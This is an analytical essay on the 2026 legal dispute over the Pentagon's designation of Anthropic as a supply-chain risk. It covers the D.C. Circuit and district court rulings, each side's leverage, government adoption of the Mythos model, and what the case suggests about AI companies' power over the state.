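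The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's final refusal and his sharpest criticism came in the same statement. Michael's memo indicates that both mattered to him. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose again when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

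The two rulings are easier to reconcile because the courts were judging different sets of actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from Pentagon work, which a failed negotiation could explain. Lin also reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic. It is hard to see why a dispute over weapons and surveillance would require the housing finance agency to stop using Claude, unless the aim was to make an example of the company.

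Neither court denied that the Pentagon may stop buying from Anthropic. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could choose not to buy the model. The dispute is about whether the government may also label the company a danger and make contractors drop it.

### Where the case stood in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expected the court to agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed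 rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not seem to have decided by early December.

Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not affect civilian agencies, but its practical reach is wider than it sounds, because contractors cannot easily tell what counts as work for the Pentagon. It is unclear, for example, whether accounting software that runs on Claude helps a company perform a defence contract. National Law Review expects some companies to drop Anthropic entirely to avoid this uncertainty.

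### What each side could do to the other

The Pentagon could hurt Anthropic most by cutting off its access to other customers. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most about $100 million a year, but Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least twenty times as much. After the announcements, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

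The damage was smaller than the company had feared. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's value had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin gave such figures little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures since March. Both points are reasonable. Anthropic could evidently survive the narrower Pentagon designation, which was in force throughout, but its success doesn't show that it would have survived a boycott by every military contractor, a group that includes many of the largest American companies.

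Anthropic could withhold a product the government valued, at least for the uses Anthropic objected to. It also had allies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, four technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban.

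Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a group aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own public warnings about frontier models as a reason for the court to side with the Pentagon.

### How Mythos changed the government's conduct

Anthropic announced Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, on 7 April, five weeks after Trump wrote of the company's products, "We don't need it, we don't want it". The company briefed senior officials and gave government partners access to the model. On 17 April Amodei discussed collaboration with senior White House officials. April news reports cited by Lin said the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA had begun to deploy it.

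The NSA is part of the Pentagon. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days. Unless the NSA had an exemption, it was adopting a new Anthropic model while the department was removing the older ones.

Lin's injunction partly explains this, because it stopped civilian agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* says the administration was reportedly letting employees and contractors use Claude in order to comply. Officials went beyond her order when they adopted a new product and invited Amodei to the White House. They did so because Mythos could find weaknesses in systems they had to defend. In September Trump signed the White House Accord beside Amodei.

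The Pentagon held to its principle and kept defending the designation in court. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Hegseth posted "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk" after the September ruling. Anthropic also kept its two limits. The government's need for the model therefore changed whom it would work with, but there is no sign that it changed the contract terms the Pentagon would accept.

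### What the dispute proves about business power

The dispute is good evidence that one leading AI company could not impose its terms on the US military. Hegseth overruled both Anthropic and the trade associations that supported it, which Krasner would count as a sign that the state has aims of its own. The Pentagon's stated aim, full control over lawful military use, concerns the country as a whole. But if Lin is right that officials wanted to punish a critic, part of their motive was unrelated to the national interest as Krasner defined it.

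The dispute is much weaker evidence that AI companies in general lack power over the government. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because OpenAI and xAI were ready to supply it, so the industry lost little business. There is no evidence that either company asked for the designation, but OpenAI gained a classified agreement the day Anthropic lost its place. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, use weaker models or force a company to comply.

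The ruling may also keep later disputes from becoming public. *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that contractors could become more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon. If they give way in private, outsiders will see fewer conflicts and may wrongly conclude that companies and the government agree.

A company that built AGI well before its competitors could demand more than Anthropic could in February 2026, because Hegseth could not have told it that he had many other suppliers. But the government would also have a much stronger reason to compel it. Hegseth threatened to apply the Defense Production Act even though Anthropic's model had several competitors, which suggests that this government would at least consider compulsion if only one company had what it needed.
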